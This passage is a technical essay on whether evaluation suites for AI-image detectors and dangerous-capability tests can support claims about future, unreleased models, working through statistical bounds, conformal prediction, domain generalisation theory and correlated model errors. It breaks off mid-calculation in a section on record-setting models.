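# Whether evaluation suites can validly cover future, unreleased AI models and generators

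## What would it mean for a test suite to cover a model that does not exist yet?

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of test items and scoring rules that researchers use to judge AI systems. Its builders can collect images only from generators that already exist, and set task difficulty only against models they can already try. People still draw conclusions about later systems from the results. A newsroom that installs software to detect synthetic images wants it to work on next year's images, and a government that tests a language model for hacking ability is usually thinking about the model's successor too.

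In the first, a generator is an AI system that produces images or other media. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, turns random noise step by step into a picture that matches a written description. A detector is a classifier that labels an item as real or AI-generated, usually by giving it a score between 0 and 1 and calling it fake if the score passes a threshold. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, built a detector by fitting a single linear formula to the output of CLIP, a large network pretrained on 400 million image–text pairs, to separate human paintings from generated ones. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, assembled a suite of 1.43 million real and synthetic images, the synthetic ones from 42 generators, and scored 35 detectors on it.

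In the second field, a dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it.

Researchers on image detection met this problem early. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Wang and colleagues asked whether one "universal" detector could recognise images from any generator built from convolutional neural networks (CNNs). They trained a detector on fakes from a single generator, ProGAN, and tested it on a suite of 11. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves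 against the other. The detector worked on many generators it had not been trained on, including StyleGAN2, which was released too late for the original suite. Wang and colleagues attributed the StyleGAN2 result to the two generators' similar building blocks and warned that such success might not last. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026), Yang, Goenawan and colleagues tested the same detector on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise instead of by training two networks against each other. The detector was right 50.6% of the time, close to chance.

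### Two cases and two ways to fail

In detection, a future generator supplies new items for testing an unchanged detector, whereas in capability testing the future model is itself tested on unchanged items.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into parts such as the task, the metric and the "evaluated subject", the system that the claim is about. An evaluator should identify the subject by name, version and, where possible, architecture, and record the tools and computing budget available to it. This is possible for a detector already in use but not for a model that nobody has trained. That is why *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) separates existing models, which evaluators can interact with, from future models, whose capabilities they have to infer.

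According to Barnett and Thiergart, AI developers' safety plans call for them to handle future models by looking for precursor capabilities, lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. If a model shows a precursor, the developer stops until it has suitable precautions in place. This works only if the precursor appears first, and early enough for someone to run the test before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart judged in 2024 that nobody could rigorously justify either assumption.

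A suite can therefore fail in two ways. The first is that its items may stop resembling what new generators produce. Gushchin and colleagues left older GAN-based generators out of REALIS partly because detectors caught their images almost perfectly in preliminary trials, so including them would have inflated the overall scores. A suite made up of such images would still run in 2026, but it would measure skill at a task that hardly matters any more.

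The other way a test suite can fail is that new models become too capable for it to measure. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded at 73% of them. In a later round of AISI tests, a newer version of the same model completed one simulated attack, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts and another, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. These simulations can still be used to tell models apart. Once several models succeed on every attempt, the test is saturated, and its score gives only a lower limit on their ability.

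The second failure is easier to notice because scores pile up at the maximum. The first gives no such signal, since an old detector run on an old suite gets the same good score every year, however much generators have changed. Capability tests can also fail without any visible sign. A low score is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the test task to do the dangerous one, and the test would miss a model that could cause the same harm another way.

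### Ranking well and still missing the fakes

Many claims about detectors rest on AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. It is calculated without a threshold, as the share of all fake-real pairs in which the fake scores higher, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

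Anyone who uses a detector to make decisions needs a threshold, and has to set it before the new generator appears. Suppose a detector scores real photographs between 0.01 and 0.05, and images from a new generator between 0.10 and 0.30. Every fake scores higher than every photograph, so the AUROC is 1. But with the threshold at 0.5, the detector labels every fake as real.

A detector can have a high AUROC on a new generator and still miss many of its fakes. In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on generators in order of release and tested it at each step on those still to come. Before it was trained on GLIDE (December 2021), the detector had a perfect AUROC on that generator but caught only 15% of its fakes. Thakur and colleagues trained five detectors on paintings from two older generators, fixed each threshold, and tested them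 on 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They based the prompts on human paintings, so that subject and style stayed comparable and mainly the generator changed. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.966 but missed 4,324 of the 10,000 fakes, compared with 0.3% on the older generators. It wrongly flagged about 19 of 10,000 human works. This test covered one new generator and one simple kind of detector, so it doesn't give a miss rate for new generators in general.

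Most of the errors are new fakes classed as real. Yang and colleagues suggest that a detector learns in training to look for particular flaws in the fakes it sees, and treats an image without those flaws as real. Photographs stay much the same, so their scores hardly change, but the scores of new fakes move towards them and cross the detector's fixed threshold. If this shift is about equal for all the new fakes, moving the threshold by one fixed amount corrects most of the errors. On a suite of eight generators, this adjustment raised one detector's average accuracy from 82% to 98%.

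Adjusting the threshold has two limits. First, it requires images from the new generator, and an unreleased generator has no images available. Yang and colleagues used 100 images from the test data by default to find the new threshold, though they did not always need to know which were fake. Second, it helps only if the detector's scores still tend to rank real and fake images differently. When they retrained the detector of Wang and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, adjusting the threshold raised its accuracy from 55% to 76% on Midjourney images, but only from 50% to 51% on images from another generator, VQDM. The scores of real and fake images presumably overlapped so much for VQDM that no threshold could separate them.

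AUROC suits someone who sorts images from most to least suspicious and checks the top ones by hand. A platform that blocks or labels images automatically needs to know what share of fakes it catches at its actual threshold and what share of real images it wrongly flags.

### The parts of a coverage claim

A coverage claim is a statement that a suite's result holds, within a stated error, for systems that nobody has tested. "The detector generalises to unseen generators" is too vague to count as one because it could not turn out false. Even "unseen" is ambiguous. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's standard protocol, in which researchers train a detector on images from a few generators, often just one, and test it on others. The detector has not seen images from those other generators, but the generators may be years old, and the researchers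 had access to them throughout.

A complete claim of coverage has to state whether it includes all generators, only public ones, or only those of a certain type. For images, it should also specify what processing they undergo after generation, since people compress, resize and screenshot what they post. One detector scored an AUROC of 0.973 on GenImage, an older suite, but 0.443, which is worse than guessing, on the hard, processed images of REALIS.

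A coverage claim also depends on which quantity the suite is meant to estimate. The usual choice is an average over generators, but it hides the most. If a detector's average AUROC over 14 generators is 0.934, it could score near that figure on all of them, or 0.97 on 13 and about 0.47 on the last. The worst case matters more when somebody picks the generator to get past the detector, which Thakur and colleagues point out takes no technical skill, only a switch to a newer public tool. But the worst case over all future generators is nearly impossible to bound. A middle option is the probability of failure, meaning the fraction of new generators that will push the detector below a chosen minimum, such as catching 80% of fakes.

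The claim also needs a margin of error and a confidence level, which people easily confuse. The margin of error is how far the result may differ from the stated figure, and the confidence level is how often claims made this way should turn out to be true. Testing 10,000 images from one generator is enough to estimate its miss rate to within about a percentage point, but it provides almost no information about how much the next generator will differ. Finally, the claim needs an end date, because otherwise it covers every generator that anyone will ever build.

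*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that a detector called FOX has a mean AUROC of 0.934 on 14 generators released after December 2024, including Midjourney v7 and GPT-Image-2. This result describes existing generators, but a coverage claim about future ones might read: with 90% confidence, FOX's mean AUROC will be within 0.03 of 0.934 across image generators released to the public during 2027, on images made at default settings before the end of that year. Only the 0.934 comes from the experiment. The other details are placeholders, and most of the work in making such a claim would be finding defensible values for them.

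Claims about capabilities can be written out in the same way. "Our tests would catch a dangerous model" might become "We are 90% confident that, among models this developer trains before next July using at most four times the computing power of its current best, fewer than one in twenty will fail 'The Last Ones' in all ten attempts and yet be able to take over a real corporate network of similar size." These figures, too, are only illustrative. This version at least makes clear what evidence the claim would need, including some way of learning what a model can do outside the test.

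### What could support such a claim

Sampling is one possible basis for claiming that a test suite covers future generators. If past and future generators come from a common population, results from those already tested are evidence about the next, much as a poll is evidence about people who weren't called. This argument needs an assumption such as exchangeability, which means that the order in which systems appear carries no information. It also favours collecting a wide range of generators. Gushchin and colleagues cite Park and Owens, who gathered images from 4,803 models and found that detectors generalised better as the number and variety of training generators grew.

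A second ground for claiming coverage is a shared mechanism. The number of generators tested then matters less than a reason why the next one must leave the same trace, as when StyleGAN2 reused the building blocks of earlier GANs. Xu and colleagues think such common traces are likely because different generators often share parts of their design. They also concede that a guarantee for all future models is "theoretically impossible", since a new architecture might remove the trace a detector relies on. Even a shared part is not always enough. Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo use the same autoencoder (the component that turns a compressed representation into pixels) as the generator FLUX.1-dev, yet Gushchin and colleagues found both harder to detect on average.

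The remaining option is to update the suite regularly and claim only that it keeps pace with new models, not that it covers the distant future. Epstein and colleagues found that their detector did better than chance on future generators but got worse the further ahead they looked, and concluded that developers would have to keep retraining as new models appeared. For capabilities, updating means testing each new model and writing harder tasks when the old ones saturate. The claim of coverage then has to hold only until the next update, which makes it much easier to defend. But between a system's release and that update, a detector may fail to recognise the new images at all, as Xu and colleagues note.

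## How much can a sample of generators or models prove about the next one?

A sample of generators best supports a claim about future ones if every generator, past or future, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. That assumption is generous. Real generators borrow from one another and change over the years, so the evidence is probably weaker in practice. But the assumption lets a tester calculate the most that a set of results could prove. This limit depends on how many generators the tester sampled, and hardly at all on how many images.

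### Why a million images can be a sample of five

The images in a suite come from sampling generators from a population and then sampling images from each generator. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) describes data of this kind, such as a medical database with several observations on each patient. Each patient's distribution is a random draw from a distribution over patients, and the observations on each patient are independent draws from that patient's distribution.

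Dunn and colleagues distinguish predicting another observation on a patient already in the data from predicting an observation on a new patient. More observations on the same patient help with the first task. A thousand blood-pressure readings from one person help very little with the second, because they don't show how much people differ.

The same arithmetic applies to generators. Suppose a detector's miss rate varies between generators with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a suite holds 200,000 images from each of five generators. The average miss rate on the suite estimates the average over the population, and the variance of that estimate has two parts:

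variance = (spread between generators)² ÷ number of generators + (spread between images of one generator)² ÷ total number of images

Variation between generators alone gives a standard error of 0.20/√5, or about 9 percentage points. Image sampling gives at most 0.5/√1,000,000, or 0.05 points. Ten million more images from the same five generators would reduce only the image-sampling error, which is already negligible. Halving the error from variation between generators would take 20 generators.

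The number of images still matters for judging each generator separately. With 400 images, a tester can measure a miss rate near 20% to within about four points, which is often precise enough to decide whether the detector passed or failed on that generator. In capability testing, the model takes the place of the generator, so one model's ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack help to show how often that model succeeds but are still a sample of one model.

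### What a clean record proves

Suppose a detector's developers finish it and define failure before they see any of the test generators. They might say that it fails on a generator if it catches fewer than 80% of that generator's fakes at a given threshold. If the detector fails on a share p of the population of generators, the chance that it passes on n generators drawn independently from that population is (1 − p)ⁿ.

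If p is large, a long run of passes is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n once n is more than about 20. With 36 generators and no failures, the bound is about 8%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 generators, and getting it below 1% takes 299.

| Generators tested, no failures | 95% upper bound on the chance of failing on the next | Chance that the next is worse than all those tested, at most |
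|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 16.7% |
| 14 | 19% | 6.7% |
| 36 | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 1.7% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 0.3% |

The last column rests on a different argument, explained below. The row for 14 corresponds to FOX, whose reported average AUROC of 0.934 covers 14 recent generators. Even if FOX had met a fixed threshold on all 14, that result would be consistent with it failing on nearly one in five new generators.

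One failure among 36 generators raises the bound from 8% to about 12.5%. A tester who has seen one failure needs to test 93 generators in total to get the bound below 5%.

The 8% bound also relies on the developers having chosen the detector in advance. Suppose someone tests 35 detectors on the same 36 generators and keeps one that passes on all 36. If every detector really fails on 8% of the population of generators, each has about a 5% chance of passing on all 36 by luck. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 83%. Detectors tend to fail on the same generators, so the real figure would be lower, but the 8% bound would still not apply to the detector that was kept. The simplest correction splits the 5% allowance for error equally between the 35 detectors, which raises the bound to about 17%.

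Capability claims need a sample of the same size, which is much harder to get. A developer might want to claim with 90% confidence that fewer than one in twenty of its future models will fail a hacking test despite being able to take over a real network. Under independent sampling, the developer would need 45 models without one such miss, and someone would have to establish each model's real ability without relying on the test.

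### Where the next generator would rank

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws, but it still limits the chance that the next generator will be the one a detector handles worst. With 36 tested generators and one future generator, all 37 can be ranked from the one the detector handles best to the one it handles worst. If the order of release carries no information about this ranking, the future generator is equally likely to hold any of the 37 places. The chance that it ranks last is therefore 1/37, or 2.7%. Ties can only reduce the chance that it is strictly worse than all the others, so for n tested generators that chance is at most 1/(n + 1).

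The argument doesn't assume any particular distribution of miss rates, but it does assume that the detector treats all 37 generators alike. Training the detector on the first 36 violates that assumption, because it gives the detector an advantage on them that it lacks on the new one. The argument also doesn't limit how much worse the new generator's result might be. If the lowest AUROC so far is 0.90, there is at most a 2.7% chance of a lower one, but it could be 0.89 or 0.40.

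The same 36 generators give 8% by one calculation and 2.7% by the other because the calculations measure different things. A detector that fails on 8% of the population has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing on all 36, and if it does, its chance of failing on the next is still 8%. The 2.7% is an average over all possible outcomes, including the many in which the detector fails on one of the 36, so it isn't the chance of failure for a detector already known to have a clean record. For that detector, 8% is the safer number to quote.

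### Predicting an image from a new generator

A platform may care less about whether a generator counts as a failure than about whether its detector will catch the next fake. Conformal prediction is a general method for making such predictions about the next item. It scores how unusual each past item was, ranks the scores, and uses the ranking to set a limit that the next item's score should fall within with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does need the items to be exchangeable. Images from several generators are not exchangeable, because two images from one generator resemble each other more than images from different generators do.

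As one remedy, Dunn and colleagues consider picking one observation at random from each group and discarding the rest. This leaves an ordinary sample, so the usual guarantee applies. A two-sided 95% interval then needs at least 2/0.05 − 1 = 39 groups to exclude any value, however many observations each group holds. They also study averaging the groups' distributions, which uses all the data and works with few groups, but its coverage only approaches the stated level as the number of groups grows.

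*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) presents a method that keeps all the observations and still has a guarantee for small samples. The method, hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), uses some groups to build the measure of unusualness and K others to calibrate it. Each calibration group gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its observations, so a generator with a million images counts no more than one with a hundred. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an imaginary, infinitely unusual observation that stands in for the unseen group. The limit is the point below which 90% of the total weight lies.

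For a detector, "unusual" could mean "a fake that looks real", and the method would set the threshold for calling an image fake. With 36 calibration generators, the threshold has to catch 92.5% of the calibration fakes, counting each generator equally, to guarantee 90% on a new one. With nine generators, it has to catch every calibration fake. With eight, the imaginary observation holds a ninth of the weight, which is more than the 10% of misses allowed, so the only way to keep the guarantee is to call every image fake. Five generators can support a guarantee of 83% at most, even with a million images. These guarantees don't limit false alarms, and lowering the threshold to catch more fakes will also flag more real photographs.

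The theorem behind HCP assumes that reordering the groups, or the observations within a group, leaves all probabilities unchanged. Lee and colleagues call this hierarchical exchangeability. Under that assumption, an observation from a new group falls within the limit with at least the target probability. If no two observations tie, the probability is also at most 2/(K + 1) above the target, where K is the number of groups. With 36 generators, a 90% target therefore gives a probability between 90% and about 95%.

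This coverage is marginal, meaning it is averaged over new groups and over the sets of calibration groups that the tester might have drawn. A detector that catches every fake from nine generators in ten and none from the tenth has 90% marginal coverage. A newsroom that encounters the tenth generator will miss all of its fakes, even though the guarantee holds. An unlucky set of calibration generators can also leave the true coverage below 90%, because the guarantee applies to the average over all possible sets.

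Lee and colleagues cite proofs that coverage cannot, in general, be guaranteed for each case separately. For a continuous feature and a numerical outcome, with no assumptions about the distribution, any interval with guaranteed coverage at each value of the feature must be infinitely wide. They recover part of this guarantee when there are repeated independent measurements of the same individual, using a variant of HCP that limits the average squared miss rate. Squaring gives more weight to individuals with very high miss rates. In their simulations, this variant kept miss rates low across individuals, but its intervals were wider when the underlying model fit poorly.

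Early data from the new group helps somewhat, but HCP cannot use it. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends HCP to a survey that has completed a few interviews in a new area and needs a prediction for the next one. The method keeps only the reference groups that are larger than the new group's early sample. It picks one of these at random, assigns its size to the new group and drops it from the calibration set, which restores the symmetry between groups. It then uses part of the early sample to adapt the predictions to the new group and the rest to help set the limit.

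A platform could apply the same procedure to a detector in the week after a generator's release, when it has a handful of images known to come from that generator. The coverage is still marginal. Mallick and colleagues also assume that a group's size is unrelated to what the group is like. An image suite can easily violate this assumption, for instance if its builders collect the most images from the most popular generators.

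### When the detector learned from the same generators

Developers train most detectors on output from the generators they could collect. Training selects one classifier from a huge class of candidates because it did well on those generators, so it raises the problem of the 35 detectors on a much larger scale. The cleanest solution is to keep some generators out of training and apply the zero-failure bound to them alone. Learning theory covers the harder case, where the training generators are the only evidence.

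In this literature, a domain is one source of labelled data, such as a hospital or, here, a generator's images mixed with real photographs. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, asked how many domains a learner must sample before its classifier will do acceptably on nearly all the others. Their answer depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is defined for a given pass mark, say an error of at most 30%, and a margin below it. A class of classifiers shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some classifier in the class beats the mark by more than the margin on every domain in one part and misses the mark on every domain in the other. The dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. If a class can shatter 20 generators, then for any ten of them, some classifier in the class succeeds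 on those ten and fails on the other ten.

The main theorem has three assumptions. The domains are independent draws from one distribution. Some classifier in the class beats the mark by a little more than the margin on every domain. And the learner has enough data from each sampled domain to estimate the error of every classifier there accurately. The learner then picks the classifier whose worst error over the n sampled domains is smallest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains on which this classifier misses the mark is at most a constant times

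(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

Dwork, Hu and Shao also proved that no learner can do much better. If one adds a few artificial domains to the family and tightens the pass mark slightly, the same expression is a lower bound, apart from the constant and the log² n.

The formula is consistent with the zero-failure bound. For one classifier fixed in advance, the bound is roughly log(1/δ)/n, which is the earlier 3/n when δ = 0.05. The term with d accounts for choosing the classifier on the same evidence. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so we can't use it to calculate an actual number of generators. If the constant were 1 and there were no logarithmic factor, a class with d = 10 would need about 260 generators to bound the failure rate at 5%, while a fixed detector needs 59.

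The size of d depends on the classifiers and how varied the domains are. Dwork, Hu and Shao relate it to the VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's flexibility, which is the largest number of individual items the class can label in every possible way. The domain shattering dimension is at most about the VC dimension times the logarithm of 1/margin, but it can be far smaller, and it is 1 if all the domains are sufficiently alike. Nobody can tell from the present generators how alike future ones will be, or whether a single good classifier exists for all of them.

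The margin matters a great deal. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies predictors that may return several labels at once, such as both "real" and "fake" when the evidence is unclear, and it uses an exact pass mark with no margin. Linear predictors with two or more input features can then produce every possible pattern of passes and fails on some sets of domains of any size, so no finite sample of domains is enough for a guarantee that covers all such predictors at once. Thakur and colleagues' detector, a linear formula applied to CLIP's output, is of this type. The paper shows that a finite sample is enough if the items with each label form a bell-shaped cloud whose shape, apart from its overall size, is the same in every domain, but real generators may not meet this condition.

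### Can a better training method make up for too few generators?

The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means pooling the data from all domains and choosing the classifier with the lowest average error. ERM can choose a classifier that does badly on many domains, as an example from Dwork, Hu and Shao shows. One classifier is wrong 30% of the time on every domain. Another is never wrong on half of the domains but wrong 50% of the time, no better than chance, on the other half. ERM selects the second because its average error is only 25%.

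Many methods instead look for features that stay the same across domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ERM on seven image datasets under identical conditions. Carefully tuned ERM did at least as well overall.

*Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) gives an upper bound on the expected error on a new domain, which here means a new generator. It assumes that domains are drawn independently from some distribution, which can be any distribution, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. The bound is the training error, plus terms for the flexibility of the model class, plus two terms for sampling error. One sampling term shrinks with the total number of examples and the other only with the number of domains. For five generators with 200,000 images each, at 95% confidence, the term for images is about 0.004.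 The term for generators is about 2, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take roughly 2,000 generators. The contrast between the two terms is real, although bounds of this type are loose and detectors usually do better than they guarantee.

*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022) compares the error of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with the smallest worst-case error that any learner could achieve. In the settings it studies, no general-purpose method can improve on ERM by much. The result doesn't cover methods that use specific knowledge of how the domains are related, so a developer who knows what trace all generators must leave could still do better.

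More training domains help, but slowly in the worst case. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) constructed populations of domains for which a learner's excess error, compared with the best possible classifier, falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training domains, even with unlimited data from each. Cutting that excess error to a tenth would take a hundred times as many domains.

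They also ran a toy experiment on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label varies by domain. In the test domain, colour was uninformative and a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the best possible accuracy was 75%. ERM reached 67.0% with four training domains, 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192. Most of the gain came between four and ten domains, which is more encouraging than the theorem, although these domains differed in only one number. The datasets in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison have between three and six domains each. Even with no failures in six domains, the zero-failure bound would be 39%.

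### Without any sampling assumption

An attacker who picks a generator to get past a detector is not drawing at random, and an industry that changes direction may not be either. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops the assumption of random draws and allows an adversary to choose both the training domains and the new one. Its example is a diagnostic tool trained at well-funded hospitals and then used on rural patients from whom nobody has collected data.

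An unconditional guarantee is then impossible, because the observations are of little use if all the observed domains are identical and the new one is quite different. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu therefore prove a weaker guarantee. They assume that at least one classifier in the class has a low error on every observed domain, and they exclude every classifier whose error on any observed domain is above a set limit. With high probability, their learner's error on any new domain is at most that of the worst remaining classifier plus a small allowance.

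The value of this guarantee depends on which classifiers survive. Suppose every training generator is a GAN. A classifier that looks for traces peculiar to GANs survives, and so might one that looks for something common to all synthetic images, because the training data doesn't favour either. On images from a diffusion model, the first may do no better than chance, and the guarantee then allows the learner to do equally badly. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* gives an older statistical result that also covers an adversary, but only one limited to presenting reweighted mixtures of known sub-groups. Against that adversary, ERM, in some cases with added noise, is as good as any method in the worst case. A generator built on a new principle may not be a mixture of old ones, so this result may not apply to it.

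The 2026 work also separates the number of labelled examples needed from the number of domains needed. Under the strict rule, the total number of labelled examples has to grow in proportion to the number of domains. If the learner may compete with classifiers that pass on 99% of the observed domains rather than all of them, that total no longer depends on the number of domains. But when Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu return to random draws and ask about the next domain, the number of domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, even if fewer labelled examples are needed.

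A few labelled examples from the new domain do not help in the worst case either. The learner needs as much data from the old domains as before, until it has enough from the new one to learn from that alone. Yang and colleagues repaired a detector with about 100 images, but they changed only its threshold and relied on the new generator having shifted the scores of its fakes without mixing them up with those of real photographs. The worst-case theorem does not assume that new generators differ from old ones in this way, so the two results do not conflict.

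## Are the generators and models we can test a fair sample of those to come?

The 8% bound for a detector that passes on 36 generators holds only if those 36 and the next one are independent draws from the same population. In practice, researchers collect the systems they can get, many of which are related, and developers then build different ones, sometimes with the published tests in mind. Each departure from these conditions weakens the bound, and we can calculate by how much for most of them.

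### Which systems get into a suite

Statisticians call the list from which a sample is taken the sampling frame. For a suite of generators, the frame is whatever researchers can download or query. Epstein and colleagues left out four generators from their period, Imagen, Parti, Muse and GigaGAN, none of which had a public interface or published code. All four used alternative architectures, so the omissions were not random. DALL-E 2 was available only through a web page at the time, so Epstein and colleagues used images that people had posted on Reddit, which were presumably the ones users liked best.

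*AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) takes its 36 generators entirely from existing public image collections. The newest dates from August 2024, and the list includes one version each of Midjourney and DALL-E. *Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2024) covers 4,803 generators. Park and Owens downloaded 4,763 of them automatically from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, starting with the most popular. Only 11 of the 4,803 are commercial products.

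Capability testers have a similar problem. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public frontier models and may skip some releases. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available and partly because others had been far from the frontier.

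Suppose a share s of future generators is of a kind the frame leaves out, and the detector fails on at most a share p of the rest. It might fail on every generator of the excluded kind, so its overall failure rate could be as high as (1 − s)p + s. With p at 8% and s at 20%, that is about 26%. Testing more generators from the same frame can't bring the bound below 20%.

### Several versions of one generator

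Eight of the 14 entries in Epstein and colleagues' suite come from two families. Four are versions of Midjourney, and four are latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed version of the image. *AI-GenBench* counts Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and XL as four generators. A detector that does well or badly on one generator tends to do the same on related ones. Epstein and colleagues found that training a detector on the original latent diffusion model improved detection of its descendants and of Midjourney, whose developer has not disclosed its design.

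The effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965, corrects for this. It is the number of independent systems that would carry as much information as the related ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of systems tested, m is the size of each family, and r is the correlation between the results of two members of the same family. The effective sample size falls from n when r is 0 to the number of families when r is 1. For 36 generators in families of four with r = 0.8, it is 36/3.4, or about 11, and the zero-failure bound rises from 8% to about 25%.

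The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for this bound. If 80% of families pass or fail as a whole, and members of the other families pass or fail independently, the exact bound is about 20%. The value of 0.8 is also only an illustration.

Park and Owens's results give some idea of how much adding related generators helps. All 4,763 of the generators they collected automatically appear to be latent diffusion models, and a large fraction are adaptations of Stable Diffusion. Training on more of these generators still improved detection when the total number of images was fixed, and the benefit extended to GANs, but it levelled off beyond about 1,000 generators. A detector trained on 19 hand-picked generators of varied design did about as well on commercial generators as one trained on the 4,763, with fewer than half as many images. These results are about training, but variety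 probably matters at least as much in a test set.

Language models also resemble one another, even across companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 of them. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of highly accurate models from different companies.

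Some of this agreement comes from wrong answers that would tempt almost anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating how often other models chose each question's wrong answers. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more errors than chance would predict. On average, this was true even of the pairs whose writing was least similar, using a measure based on how well a compression program could exploit the similarities.

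Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the first implies the second. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as no more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

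Nine models may still be worth more than two as a sample of future models. Kohli calculated the correlation across questions, and any question that every current model gets wrong raises it. If the next model comes from the same population, it will probably get that question wrong too, so such shared errors make the next model easier to predict. The loss of information comes from the extra similarity within model families.

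*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of language model and prompt to check product data. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Removing the part common to all families leaves a within-family correlation of (0.53 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or about 0.29. With that value, 36 models in families of four would count as about 19, and the zero-failure bound would be about 14%. This reduces the effective number of models less than r = 0.8 does, but the estimate comes from one narrow task.

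The similarity across families becomes a problem when a new model doesn't share it. If a hacking test catches all 36 models because they all need the same intermediate step, it may miss a new model that doesn't need that step.

### When the population changes

The total variation distance, d, between two populations is the most that the probability of any single event can differ between them. "The detector fails on this generator" is one such event, so the failure rate on future generators is at most the past rate plus d. If the bound for past generators is 8% and d is 0.1, the bound for future ones is 18%. When an industry switches to a new architecture, most new generators may be of a kind that no earlier suite contained, in which case d is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

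Nobody knows d in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that d is impractical to estimate even for two existing populations unless their probability densities are known. It can also be far too pessimistic, because it counts every difference between the populations, including those that don't affect the detector. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) describes a case in which bounds based on total variation cannot establish 90% coverage at any setting. A narrower measure, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, can guarantee 90% coverage in the same case.

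A tester can also reduce the harm from drift by giving older systems less weight. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, showed how much coverage conformal prediction can lose when the population changes, and how weights limit the loss. Suppose that d grows by 0.01 with each release and that the tester has one score from each of 36 past generators. With equal weights, coverage could fall as much as 32 percentage points below the target. If the newest generator has a weight of 0.9 and each earlier one has 10% less weight than the next, the maximum fall is about 15 points. But the weights then add up to only 8.8, so the tester has given up most of the sample and is just short of the nine full generators that a 90% target requires.

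### Do new models keep setting records?

For capabilities, there is a simple way to check whether the order of release matters. A model sets a record if it scores higher than every earlier model. As with the ranking of generators, the last of n exchangeable models sets a record with probability 1/n if no two scores tie. Adding up these chances, as *Extremes and Records* (2019) does, gives the expected number of records. For ten models it is

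1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9

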